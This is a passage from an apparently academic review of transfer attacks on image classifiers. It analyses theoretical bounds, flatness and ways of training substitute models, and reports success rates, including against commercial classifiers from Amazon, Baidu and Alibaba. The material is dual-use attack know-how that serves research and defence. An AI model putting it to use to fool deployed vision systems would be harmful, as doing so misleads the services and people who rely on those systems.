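The proof adapts a method from domain adaptation, the study of models that are trained on one data distribution and applied to another. Standard bounds in that field include an explicit term for sampling error. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives this term as a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})/n}$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the class from which training picks a model. In a generator attack, training also picks the generator, so the sampling error also depends on the class of generators.

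Zhao and colleagues measure success on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, which were not used to train the generator. Their success rates therefore don't depend on $\Omega$ being small. They don't report success rates on the training images, so their results can't be used to estimate the attack generalisation error.

### How large the disagreement can be

The bound holds for every member of $\mathcal{F}$, so, apart from sampling error, it cannot be lower than the attack's failure rate on the most resistant member. A single robust model in the class therefore makes the bound useless for all the others.

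Zhao and colleagues' results include such a case. The attack they built on a ResNet-50 made the network output the chosen label on 98.3% of images. The success rate was 93.9% on a ResNet-152 but only 0.9% on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. If the class contains this robust network, the bound on the failure rate is at least 99% for every target, including the ResNet-152, on which the attack actually failed for 6% of images.

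The M3D attack is designed to make the disagreement small. It uses two substitutes of the same architecture and trains them to classify ordinary images correctly while disagreeing as much as possible on attacked ones. The generator learns to make both substitutes output the chosen label and to reduce their disagreement. Training alternates between the substitutes and the generator, as in the adversarial example game.

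Two trained networks can only give a lower limit on the largest disagreement in the class, since another pair might disagree more. If the estimate is too low, the resulting bound may be lower than the true failure rate. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) reports this problem in a related setting, where researchers bound a classifier's error on new data by training a second model to disagree with it. As the share of attacked images rose from zero to half, the bound increasingly underestimated the actual error.

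### The model-shift gap

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, keep the target population in the bound instead of taking the worst pair in a class. They consider one altered image $\hat x$ and use a loss that measures the attack's failure, so the attacker wants it to be low. Let $R_S(\hat x)$ be the expected failure over a population of substitutes and $R_T(\hat x)$ the expected failure over a population of targets. Then

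$$R_T(\hat x)=R_S(\hat x)+\underbrace{\big[R_T(\hat x)-R_S(\hat x)\big]}_{\text{model-shift gap}}.$$

One could bound the gap by the total variation distance between the substitute and target populations, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of models. This distance has its maximum value, 1, whenever no network can come from both populations, as with convolutional substitutes and transformer targets, even if the networks behave identically.

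Zheng and colleagues define a narrower measure, the adversarial model discrepancy. It considers only altered images that already work well on the substitutes, meaning those within the budget whose expected failure $R_S$ is at most $r$. In the total-variation case, the discrepancy is

$$D_r=\sup_{x':\,R_S(x')\le r}\big|R_T(x')-R_S(x')\big|.$$

For a loss between 0 and 1, Corollary 1 bounds the model-shift gap by $D_r$. (The printed version divides $D_r$ by a constant of at most 1, and the bound is tightest when that constant is 1.) The bound follows from the definition of $D_r$, since $\hat x$ is one of the images over which the supremum is taken. It is informative only if there is a separate reason to think that $D_r$ is small.

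A version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence has a similar difficulty, because the discrepancy is infinite if an altered image fools every substitute and some targets resist it. The attacker can give the discrepancy less weight by adding a multiple of $r$ to the bound. The added term is small when $r$ is close to zero, but reducing the weight doesn't help when the discrepancy is infinite.

The experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that $D_r$ can be large even when the substitutes are varied. Their substitutes included ordinary and adversarially trained networks, both convolutional and transformer-like, and they tested the same altered images on 31 targets of these four kinds. The average failure rate was 20% on ordinary convolutional networks and 80% on adversarially trained transformer-like ones. These figures are 60 points apart, so the failure rate on the substitutes must differ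 from at least one of them by 30 points or more. If each group of targets counts as a separate population, the average discrepancy is therefore at least 0.30 for one of them.

### Flatness and the number of coordinates

An attacker with $N$ substitutes can measure only the average failure on them, $\hat R_S$. Theorem 3 of Zheng and colleagues relates this average to $R_S$ using a PAC-Bayes bound, which controls the average performance of a randomly chosen candidate instead of a single one. For an image with $d$ coordinates, it states that with probability at least $1-\omega$,

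$$R_S(\hat x)\ \le\ \max_{\|u\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(\hat x+u)+\sqrt{\frac{\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log N}{d}}\big)^2\Big)+\log\frac N\omega+\cdots}{2(N-1)}}.$$

The dots stand for lower-order terms. The maximum is the highest average failure loss at any point within distance $\rho$ of the altered image. If it is close to $\hat R_S(\hat x)$, the failure loss is flat around the image. This is flatness with respect to changes in the image, not in a network's weights.

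The bound depends on the number of coordinates $d$ because the proof has to replace the altered image with a probability distribution over images. In the standard argument, a wide distribution centred on the original image represents what the attacker could have chosen before seeing the substitutes, and a narrower one centred on $\hat x$ represents the final choice. The bound includes a term for the information needed to get from the first to the second. If the narrow distribution has radius $\rho$, its variance in each coordinate is about $\rho^2/d$, while that of the wide distribution is about $(\varepsilon^2+\rho^2)/d$. Each coordinate adds half the logarithm of the ratio of the wide variance to the narrow one, so the total is $\frac d2\log(1+\varepsilon^2/\rho^2)$, which grows with every added pixel, even one that has no effect on any classifier.

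The table gives the square-root term for $\omega=0.05$, without the lower-order part. The loss itself is at most 1.

| Colour image | Coordinates | Substitutes | Flatness radius | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 10 | Equal to the budget | 8 |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 10 | Equal to the budget | 54 |
| 299 by 299 | 268,203 | 200 | Equal to the budget | 15 |
| 299 by 299 | 268,203 | 200 | One-eighth of the budget | 38 |

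The last row matches the main experiments by Zheng and colleagues. Their search for the worst nearby point takes five steps of 0.1/255, so it can move each pixel by at most 0.5/255. Their perturbation budget is 4/255.

These figures use the same norm for the budget and the radius. Zheng and colleagues define the budget in the max norm but the radius in the Euclidean norm, and their formula does not convert between them. A max-norm budget of $\varepsilon$ allows a Euclidean length of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the standard argument would need $d\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, which makes the term larger for any given Euclidean radius.

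A larger radius reduces the square-root term but weakens the other part of the bound. If $\rho$ equals the Euclidean budget, the unaltered image is within distance $\rho$ of $\hat x$. Accurate substitutes classify that image correctly, so the maximum failure is close to 1 however many substitutes the attacker has. A useful bound therefore needs a radius smaller than the perturbation. If the perturbation uses the full budget, the attacker needs more than about 26,400 independent substitutes for a 224 by 224 image, and more than about 570 for a CIFAR-10 image, just to bring the square-root term below 1.

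Zheng and colleagues used 200 substitutes, made up of 40 checkpoints from each of five training runs. They argue that checkpoints saved during training at a constant learning rate approximate random draws from a population. However, the theorem assumes independent draws, and successive checkpoints are related.

### What an attacker can estimate

Theorem 4 combines the two results. In the total-variation case, it becomes

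$$R_T(\hat x)\ \le\ \max_{\|u\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(\hat x+u)+D_r+\text{the square-root term}.$$

An attacker can compute some parts of this bound and of the bound by Zhao and colleagues, but not all of them.

| Term | Bound | What the attacker can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the substitutes at hand | Both | Can measure it directly |
| Highest failure near the altered image | Zheng and colleagues | A gradient search gives a lower limit |
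| Largest disagreement in the class | Zhao and colleagues | Training two models to disagree gives a lower limit |
| Adversarial model discrepancy | Zheng and colleagues | Needs access to the target population |
| Sampling term | Both | Depends on the attack's capacity or the number of coordinates, and is often above 1 |

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the terms involving the targets are intractable and use them only to guide the choice of substitutes. Zhao and colleagues avoid needing the target by assuming that it belongs to a known class, but an attacker can't confirm that assumption without access to the target.

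### Whether flatness is enough

Several attacks search for altered images in flat regions of the loss, on the theory that a small difference between models would then weaken the attack less. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced one of these attacks, PGN, and found in experiments that flatness improved transfer, but noted that a theoretical analysis was still missing.

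Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, tried to supply such a bound. They bound the expected squared difference between the target's loss and the substitute's loss on altered images by the sum $K$ of three terms. The first measures how much the two models' losses and gradients differ on unaltered images. The second grows with the squared length of the substitute's gradient at the altered image, and the third grows with the substitute's second derivatives there.

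A point is usually called flat if its gradient is small, but its second derivatives may still be large. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\sin(x^2)$. At its peak near $x=1.25$, the slope is zero and the second derivative is about $-6.3$. At $x=0.81$, the slope is about 1.3 and the second derivative is about zero. Minimising the slope alone therefore doesn't minimise the sum of the absolute values of the slope and the second derivative. However, an attacker also wants a high loss, and the peak is better for that.

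The example supports the claim that a small gradient is not enough, but the theorem is less secure. It applies to small perturbations and uses only the target's behaviour on unaltered images. A target could match the substitute closely on those images and still resist the attack once the perturbation is large enough for the target's curvature to matter. A max-norm budget of 16/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image allows a perturbation with a squared Euclidean length of about 593. For a perturbation of that size, a gradient of length 0.1 adds at least 5.9 to $K$.

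The last step of the theorem also fails. Write $\ell_S$ and $\ell_T$ for the substitute's and the target's loss on the altered image. From the bound on their squared difference, Fan and colleagues conclude that

$$\ell_T^2\ \ge\ \big|\ell_S^2-K\big|.$$

If $\ell_S=2$, $\ell_T=1$ and $K=1$, the squared difference is within the bound, but the conclusion would require 1 to be at least 3. The absolute value is also a problem because, once $K$ exceeds $\ell_S^2$, a greater difference between the models would guarantee a higher loss on the target. The valid conclusion is that the expected loss on the target is at least the expected loss on the substitute minus $\sqrt K$. This lower bound still increases as $K$ decreases, but it gives no information when $\sqrt K$ exceeds the substitute's expected loss.

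In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to searching for flat regions, which is that a region may look flat close to the altered image but have sharp changes nearby. They call this deceptive flatness. Their flatness measure combines the largest rise in the attack's failure loss within a given radius with the largest gradient in the same neighbourhood. They bound the target's average failure loss near the altered image in terms of the source model's loss, this measure and the largest difference between the two models' losses in the neighbourhood.

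Within a Euclidean ball, the loss can't rise by more than the radius times the largest gradient norm, so using the rise alone gives a bound at least as tight as using both measures. The case for combining them therefore rests on experiments. With an Inception-v3 network as the substitute, the attack by Zhang and colleagues fooled a ViT on 56.7% of images, compared with 50.7% for PGN.

### Bounds under other assumptions

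An attacker who knows roughly how targets vary can use a different kind of guarantee. Proposition 3 in *One Attack to Fool Them All* considers a set of substitute conditions, on which an attack has a mean score $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. If somebody changes the weights given to these conditions, the new mean is at least

$$\mu-\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma,$$

where $\kappa$ limits the chi-squared divergence between the new weights and the old. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose that all the new weight falls evenly on some quarter of the conditions. Then $\kappa=3$, and an attack with $\mu=0.8$ and $\sigma=0.2$ keeps a mean score of at least 0.45.

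This result favours attacks whose success varies little across the substitutes. But reweighting can't add weight to a condition that had none, so the guarantee doesn't cover an unfamiliar target. According to the paper, one must separately relate the target's score to the substitute conditions, and similar internal representations are not enough to establish that relation.

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) makes the required assumption about targets explicit. It concerns generated images that contain additional content, called a carrier, related to the label the attacker wants. A target is sure to output that label if its discrepancy is below $\gamma^2/2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the label would win in the ideal case. If the expected discrepancy over targets is at most $\bar\kappa$, Markov's inequality implies a transfer rate of at least

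$$1-\frac{2\bar\kappa}{\gamma^2}.$$

With $\gamma=1$ and $\bar\kappa=0.1$, the attack is guaranteed to fool at least 80% of targets, but the guarantee falls to zero when $\bar\kappa=0.5$. The bound has no dimension term because the assumption already limits how far the unseen targets can differ.

A defender may instead want an upper limit on how often attacks transfer. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) builds on such a limit, which Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 for two models with smooth losses. Smoother losses, smaller gradients and less similar gradient directions between the two models each lower the limit. It holds only for small budgets. A defender can check its conditions against a substitute that an attacker is likely to use, but the attacker can't check them because they can't inspect the defender's model.

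### Loose bounds as guides to design

Zheng and colleagues argue that their bound is useful, even though nobody can compute it, because it shows what an attack should control. They classify earlier attacks by which terms of the bound each one addresses. Momentum methods reduce failure on the available substitutes, flatness methods also reduce failure nearby, and methods that transform the input imitate a wider range of models. Their own attack, DRAP, searches for flat regions across a deliberately varied set of substitutes.

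The objection is that a bound of 54 on a loss that can't exceed 1 is compatible with every possible result, so it can't explain why an attack succeeded. Adding substitutes lowers the bound to 15, which is still too high to guarantee anything. The bound may be useful for choosing what to try, but only experiments can show whether one of its terms matters.

Some experiments support these suggestions. Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of their attack, starting from a ResNet-50 and targeting a ResNet-152. The attack succeeded 78.4% of the time with one fixed substitute, 79.5% with two trainable ones, and 93.9% when it also used the disagreement between them. Against a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, the three rates were 24.2%, 31.5% and 65.4%. Most of the gain came from the disagreement term rather than the second substitute.

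For DRAP, the choice of substitutes seems to matter more than flatness. A basic iterated attack on five pretrained substitutes succeeded on 22.2% of attempts, averaged over the 31 targets, and an earlier attack that searches for flat regions reached 25.4% with the same five. DRAP reached 46.1% with its 200 checkpoints, and 43.6% without the flatness penalty. DRAP also uses momentum, so the choice of substitutes may not explain the whole difference. When Zheng and colleagues combined DRAP with random resizing and padding of the images, the flatness penalty added only 1.1 percentage points.

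The success of TPA, the attack that Fan and colleagues derived from their bound, depends heavily on the test. TPA penalises large gradients at random points around the altered image, which discourages steep slopes and strong curvature. In their test, with a ResNet-50 as the substitute and a budget of 16/255, it fooled a ViT on 93.5% of images, compared with 43.1% for a momentum attack. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, with five substitutes and a budget of 4/255, TPA averaged 28.2% and a momentum attack 30.1%.

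## Experiments that change how the substitute is trained

An attacker who can't control the target can still choose how to train the substitute. Wang and Farnia found that training the substitute with spectral normalisation or early stopping raised the transfer rate. They attribute the improvement to the substitute generalising better from its training images to new ones. Later experiments confirm that the training method strongly affects transfer, but they mostly support other explanations.

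### Spectral normalisation and early stopping

Wang and Farnia used three sets of small colour images: CIFAR-10 (ten categories), CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They trained the substitute, an AlexNet or an Inception network, on one half of the training images, using adversarial training with PGD. They trained the targets, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18, on the other half with ordinary training. All the networks trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The attacks were FGM, an iterated form of FGM, and PGD with 15 steps.

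For spectral normalisation, they reported results for the cap that did best on validation images. For early stopping, they reserved 30% of the test images for validation and stopped training at the point where the substitute did best on those images. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for an AlexNet substitute and PGD with a Euclidean budget, with a separate baseline run for each method.

| AlexNet training | Substitute's accuracy gap | Transfer rate, VGG-16 | Transfer rate, ResNet-18 |
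|---|---|---|---|
| Without spectral normalisation | 0.545 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| With spectral normalisation | 0.342 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Without early stopping | 0.579 | 0.098 | 0.077 |
| With early stopping | 0.061 | 0.154 | 0.136 |

The main results cover three datasets, two substitutes and three attacks, which gives 18 such comparisons for each method. In all 36 comparisons across the two methods, the gap narrowed and transfer to both targets rose by 2 to 15 percentage points.

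### What the accuracy gap measures

The gap in these results is the difference between the substitute's training and test accuracy, not the attack generalisation error that Theorem 1 bounds. The supplement by Wang and Farnia lists both accuracies for each gap and describes them as accuracies on attacked images. Without spectral normalisation, AlexNet correctly labelled 99.9% of its attacked training images but only 45.4% of the attacked test images. The attack therefore fooled AlexNet on 0.1% of the training images and 54.6% of the test images. If the target class contained only this AlexNet, and the loss counted errors, the attack generalisation error would be about $-0.545$, which is the accuracy gap with its sign reversed. With spectral normalisation it would be $-0.342$. For this class, narrowing the accuracy gap raises the attack generalisation error, which regularisation should keep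 low.

This choice of class is artificial, because a transfer attack is aimed at other models, but it shows that we can't simply use one gap in place of the other. Wang and Farnia connect the two gaps by arguing that stronger regularisation makes the attack transfer worse on training images, so if it transfers better on test images, its generalisation error must have fallen. The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but they report no transfer rates on training images. The premise is false for attacks on AlexNet itself, where spectral normalisation raised the success rate on training images from 0.1% to 13.9%.

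### An experiment that would measure the attack's error

In the split design, the substitute is trained on one half of the training data (A) and the targets on the other half (B). As in the MNIST experiment, the only addition needed is to attack the images in A as well as the test images. For a single target, the average loss on A minus the average loss on the test images estimates the attack generalisation error. For a class of targets, the experimenter compares the lowest average loss that any member has on each set, and can look for more resistant members by training more networks on attacked images from B.

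Repeating this with and without regularisation would show whether regularisation reduces overfitting or makes the attack stronger on all images. CIFAR-10 has enough data for the test, because with 25,000 images in A, 10,000 test images and transfer rates near 10%, chance alone would rarely produce a difference above 0.007 for a given substitute and target.

If spectral normalisation had only removed overfitting and left the transfer rate on A unchanged, the unregularised attack would need a rate of at least about 16% on A to explain the improvement on test images. This seems unlikely given a supplementary result, in which Wang and Farnia computed transfer rates on only those test images where the attack fooled neither the regularised nor the unregularised substitute. For AlexNet and PGD, the rate on VGG-16 was 3.7% without spectral normalisation and 7.7% with it. The unregularised attack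 almost never fooled AlexNet on AlexNet's training images, so its transfer rate on those images may be closer to 3.7% than to 16%, which would make its generalisation error negative. This is only a hint, since test images that resist an attack may differ from training images in other ways.

### Where the gap and the transfer rate part ways

In the AlexNet example, early stopping narrowed the accuracy gap by 0.52 and spectral normalisation by 0.20, yet each raised the transfer rate on VGG-16 by about 0.06. If the gap determined the transfer rate, early stopping should have raised it far more than spectral normalisation did.

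The supplementary results for different spectral caps are more revealing. The next table shows AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the one-step attack, FGM.

| Spectral cap | Gap, Euclidean attack | Transfer to VGG-16 | Gap, max-norm attack | Transfer to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.147 | 0.487 | 0.199 |
| 1.3 | 0.504 | 0.132 | 0.610 | 0.169 |
| 1.6 | 0.526 | 0.115 | 0.632 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.108 | 0.580 | 0.128 |
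| 3 | 0.504 | 0.098 | 0.565 | 0.115 |
| None | 0.505 | 0.089 | 0.596 | 0.102 |

The transfer rate falls steadily as the cap loosens, but the gap does not follow the same order. Under the Euclidean attack, three of these networks have gaps of 0.504 or 0.505, but their transfer rates are 0.132, 0.098 and 0.089. Under the max-norm attack, a cap of 1.3 widens the gap slightly compared with no cap and raises the transfer rate by two-thirds. For Inception on SVHN, caps of 1.3 and 3 produced similar gaps of 0.362 and 0.358, but transfer rates to VGG-16 of 0.223 and 0.121.

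The CIFAR-10 results contain 36 comparisons between a capped substitute and its uncapped baseline. In 25 of them, the gap and the transfer rate to VGG-16 moved in opposite directions, as Wang and Farnia would expect. Both rose in eight and both fell in three. A few of these exceptions may be noise, since some of the changes are tiny and the reported spread for comparable transfer rates is about 0.01. The tightest cap always gave the smallest gap and the highest transfer rate. The main results include only the best cap for each setting, which makes the association look more regular than it is.

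### Errors in the tables and runs with shared data

Some of the published numbers are clearly wrong. For SVHN and Euclidean FGM, the supplement has identical accuracies, gaps and transfer rates for Inception and AlexNet at five of the six cap settings. The baselines in the early-stopping results suggest that these numbers belong to Inception. The supplement's early-stopping transfer rates for images that fooled neither substitute are also copied. One column repeats the spectral-normalisation results, and the other repeats ordinary transfer rates.

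Another error affects the runs in which the substitute and the targets were trained on the same images. The reported transfer rate for an unregularised Inception network on CIFAR-10 is 0.995 on VGG-16 and 0.108 on ResNet-18. The early-stopping results list a rate of 0.010 on VGG-16 for the same kind of run. Both VGG-16 figures are probably misprints for something near 0.10. If 0.995 were correct, spectral normalisation would have cut the transfer rate from 99.5% to 17.6%.

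The runs with shared training data contain 12 comparisons on two targets each. Regularisation narrowed the gap and raised the transfer rate in every case except the one with the 0.995 entry. With PGD on CIFAR-10, for instance, spectral normalisation narrowed Inception's gap from 0.398 to 0.213 and raised its transfer rate on VGG-16 from 0.129 to 0.183. The other cases agree with the main results, so the benefit of regularisation doesn't depend on splitting the data.

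Sharing the data made little difference to the transfer rates themselves. The corresponding rates with separate halves were 0.104 and 0.150. For AlexNet with FGM and early stopping, sharing the data lowered the rate from 0.152 to 0.132. In the MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, however, sharing data mattered more than sharing an architecture. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason for the different results.

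### Accurate substitutes are not always good ones

Researchers had already disagreed about whether accurate networks make good substitutes. Wang and Farnia report that Wu, Zhu and colleagues found in 2018 that attacks from more accurate networks tended to transfer better, while *LGV*, a 2022 paper by Gubri, Cordy and others, found that the most accurate network was not the best substitute. In 2019, Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred better from less complex substitutes, and from those whose gradients pointed in similar directions to the target's. Complexity here means how much the loss landscape varies, which depends on its number of local optima.

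Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, cite Demontis and colleagues' result and respond to Wang and Farnia. They trained ResNet-18 substitutes on CIFAR-10 in many ways. Some methods augmented the training data: Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Others penalised the network's sensitivity to changes in its input. Another, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), seeks weights whose training loss stays low under the worst small change to them.

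The table gives their ordinary accuracies, on unattacked images, and the transfer rates for PGD with a max-norm budget of 8/255.

| Substitute's training | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Transfer to VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 5.6 | 71.4 |
| Strong Mixup | 96.1 | 3.9 | 27.6 |
| Strong CutMix | 95.9 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 92.8 | 7.2 | 93.2 |
| SAM | 95.2 | 4.8 | 94.1 |
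| SAM with a penalty on output sensitivity | 95.2 | 4.8 | 96.6 |

Strong Mixup and CutMix gave the smallest gaps and by far the lowest transfer rates in this table. The input-gradient penalty gave the largest gap, yet its transfer rate was nearly 22 points above that of standard training. Across 24 combinations of dataset, target and budget, the correlation between the substitute's accuracy and its transfer rate lay between $-0.26$ and $0.29$. The substitutes were all fairly accurate, so this doesn't mean that a very poor classifier would transfer as well.

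Two other properties predicted transfer much better. Similarity between the substitute's and the target's input gradients correlated with the transfer rate at 0.59 to 0.92, and smoothness at 0.41 to 0.77. Together they explained 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer rates. An attacker can measure smoothness on the substitute alone but needs the target to measure gradient similarity.

These properties help explain why data augmentation failed. The average cosine between the gradients of a standard ResNet-18 and those of a VGG-16 was 0.141. CutMix augmentation reduced it to 0.036, while SAM raised it to 0.196. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less certain labels, made the substitute smoother but reduced the cosine to 0.047, and its attacks transferred worse than those from standard training. Smoothness therefore helps only if the substitute's gradients remain sufficiently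 aligned with the target's.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of spectral normalisation to the smoother networks it produces. This explanation fits the AlexNet results, in which transfer followed the cap on the spectral norm more closely than it followed the accuracy gap.

They also tested attacks on commercial image classifiers from Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, using substitutes trained on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack from a standard substitute succeeded against Alibaba's classifier on 52.2% of images. CutMix reduced this to 29.2%, while SAM with an input-gradient penalty raised it to 93.4%. The ranking was the same for Amazon and Baidu at that budget, but the differences were smaller.

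### Early stopping and sharpness

Early stopping appears to offer the best support for Wang and Farnia's explanation, because it is a standard remedy for overfitting. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) examined why it helps transfer. They trained a ResNet-50 substitute on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. Transfer to each of ten targets peaked between epochs 51 and 55. By the end of training, the substitute had become more accurate on ordinary test images, but its attacks transferred less well.

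Gubri and colleagues found evidence against a popular explanation for why transfer declines late in the substitute's training. The explanation was that networks first learn robust features, which remain useful under small changes to the image, and later learn non-robust features, which transfer poorly. They trained substitutes on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. If the explanation were right, transfer from the substitute trained on the non-robust version should keep improving as it learns more of those features. Instead, transfer from both substitutes peaked at about the same stages and then declined. When they trained the targets on the altered data instead, the same stage of the substitute's training worked best against both kinds of target.

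When the learning rate dropped once, at epoch 50, 75, 100 or 125, transfer peaked just after the drop. A drop at epoch 25 produced a smaller peak, and a constant learning rate produced none.

Gubri and colleagues measured the sharpness of the loss, meaning how steeply the training loss curves upwards as the network's weights change. Zheng and colleagues instead studied flatness around an altered image. When the learning rate dropped, the curvature in the sharpest direction and the total curvature over all directions both fell abruptly in Gubri and colleagues' measurements. As training continued, sharpness slowly rose again and transfer declined.

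They then reduced sharpness directly by training substitutes with SAM, which searches a neighbourhood of the weights for the worst loss. Their neighbourhood was unusually large, with a radius given as 0.3 in the main text and 0.4 in the supplement. The next table shows the average success rate on ten targets with a max-norm budget of 4/255.

| ResNet-50 training | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
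| Standard, to the end | 56.1 | 17.8 |
| Standard, stopped early | 70.2 | 20.0 |
| SAM with a large neighbourhood | 85.5 | 48.8 |

This version of SAM beat early stopping by 15.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 28.8 on ImageNet. The comparison is fair to early stopping because the stopping point was chosen by measuring transfer on a separate set of targets rather than by the substitute's accuracy.

The improvement did not come from better accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the substitute's test accuracy was 94.5% with full standard training and 94.6% with large-neighbourhood SAM. On ImageNet, large-neighbourhood SAM lowered it from 75.7% to 74.5%. SAM with its usual, smaller neighbourhood was more accurate on CIFAR-10 (95.3%) but had a lower transfer rate (77.3%). A refined version of large-neighbourhood SAM reached 95.9% accuracy, but its transfer rate of 85.7% was almost the same as the unrefined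 version's.

### Does better generalisation cause better transfer?

These results rule out the general claim that a substitute must generalise better to transfer better. Large-neighbourhood SAM raised transfer by 29 points on CIFAR-10 with no real change in test accuracy, and the strong augmentations improved generalisation but greatly reduced transfer. The results don't rule out a link between generalisation and transfer in the setting Wang and Farnia studied. Wang and Farnia used adversarially trained substitutes and measured the generalisation gap on attacked images, whereas Gubri and colleagues report ordinary test accuracy.

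The difference in setting also explains why the two sets of early-stopping results look contradictory. Adversarially trained networks can overfit badly. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Farnia's AlexNet correctly labelled 100% of attacked training images but only 42.1% of attacked test images by the end of training. Early stopping raised the test figure to 48.7% and also improved transfer. In the experiments by Gubri and colleagues, ordinary accuracy was still rising when transfer began to fall, so stopping early improved transfer but sacrificed some accuracy.

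Spectral normalisation and early stopping, the two interventions in Wang and Farnia's experiments, affected more than the accuracy gap. Spectral normalisation makes the substitute smoother, and early stopping may leave it in a flatter region of the loss. Either effect could improve both transfer and generalisation without one causing the other. The experiments still support both methods as practical ways to strengthen an attack from an adversarially trained substitute. They have no bearing on Theorem 1, because none of them measures the attack generalisation error.

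Sharpness is a better explanation than the accuracy gap, but an incomplete one. Averaging a network's weights over the last part of training is also known to reach a flatter region, yet it raised transfer on CIFAR-10 only to 60.3%, compared with 70.2% for early stopping. Stronger weight decay did not help. For ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 substitutes, the best setting was the one used to train the targets. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM usually outperformed the penalties on input sensitivity on CIFAR-10 but did worse than them on ImageNette.

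### Adversarially trained substitutes

Wang and Farnia trained their substitutes adversarially, which matters as much as the regularisation they were testing. In a supplementary comparison, PGD attacks generated on an Inception network transferred to VGG-16 at a rate of 2.4% when the Inception network was trained ordinarily and 10.6% when it was trained adversarially. Early stopping raised these rates to 11.3% and 19.8%. Stopping ordinary training early was about as effective as completing adversarial training, and combining the two was better than either alone.

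Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training with small perturbations improved transfer, but that large ones could undo the benefit. Against Alibaba's classifier, with the same attack budget of 16/255, the success rate was 52.2% with standard training, 82.6% when the training perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 1, and 60.0% when the limit was 5. They attribute this to a trade-off in which most of the gain in smoothness comes from small training perturbations, while gradient similarity keeps falling as the perturbations grow.

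The more recent *Defense That Attacks* tested a wider range of architectures. It compared standard and adversarially trained versions of four small ImageNet substitutes, three convolutional networks and one transformer. The targets were eight larger networks, also in both versions. The attack was an iterated method with momentum and a max-norm budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

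| Substitute | Adversarially trained targets (%) | Standard targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Standard | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Adversarially trained substitutes produced stronger attacks on both kinds of target, by 35 points on adversarially trained targets but only 6 on standard ones. The figures include images that the targets would have misclassified without an attack, so comparing rows within a column, where the targets are the same, is more reliable than comparing columns.

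Attacks made on a more robust substitute don't necessarily transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong direct attack. It then uses a representative model from each tenth of the ranking as the substitute and tests nine transfer attacks on the other defended models. For each attack, the correlation between the substitute's robustness and transfer was between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. With only about ten substitutes, chance could produce a correlation of 0.5 when there is no relationship, or a low correlation when there is a moderate one. All the substitutes were defended models, so the result doesn't conflict with the advantage of adversarial training over standard training.

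### Transformers and older networks

In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues recommend testing attacks on convolutional networks, transformers and defended models. The experiments by Gubri and colleagues support this recommendation, because similar average success rates hid a large difference on transformers. Large-neighbourhood SAM and light adversarial training averaged 48.8% and 49.7% on ten ImageNet targets, eight of which were convolutional networks. On the two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-S, SAM succeeded on only 4.0% and 8.2% of images, compared with 17.4% and 16.8% for light adversarial training and 1.8% and 3.3% for standard training.

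Transformers often make poor substitutes too, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because transformers are usually trained with strong data augmentation. They compared two public versions of ViT-B/16, a standard one and one trained with SAM. The SAM version had lower ImageNet accuracy (80.2% vs. 84.5%) but a higher average transfer rate on six convolutional targets (60.6% vs. 38.9%). Unlike the SAM version, the standard one was pretrained on a larger dataset and trained with strong augmentation, so the improvement may not come from SAM alone.

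The substitute's architecture can matter even without special training. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses a generative model to alter images and compares ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 as substitutes. The attack was strongest with VGG-16, averaging 98.4% success, which the paper attributes to that network's simpler and more generic features. VGG-16 is also the oldest of the three and the least accurate on ImageNet.

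## Experiments that vary the images an attack is learned from

The attack generalisation error is easy to measure for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image. In Wang and Farnia's theorem, the sample affects the attack only through the substitute's weights. A universal perturbation is instead fitted directly to a set of $n$ images, so an experimenter can hold the model fixed and subtract the perturbation's score on new images from its score on those $n$. Where researchers have published both scores, they differ by a few percentage points at most. Recent methods need only a few hundred images, while a simple proof of the same result requires hundreds of thousands.

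### Fitting one perturbation to many images

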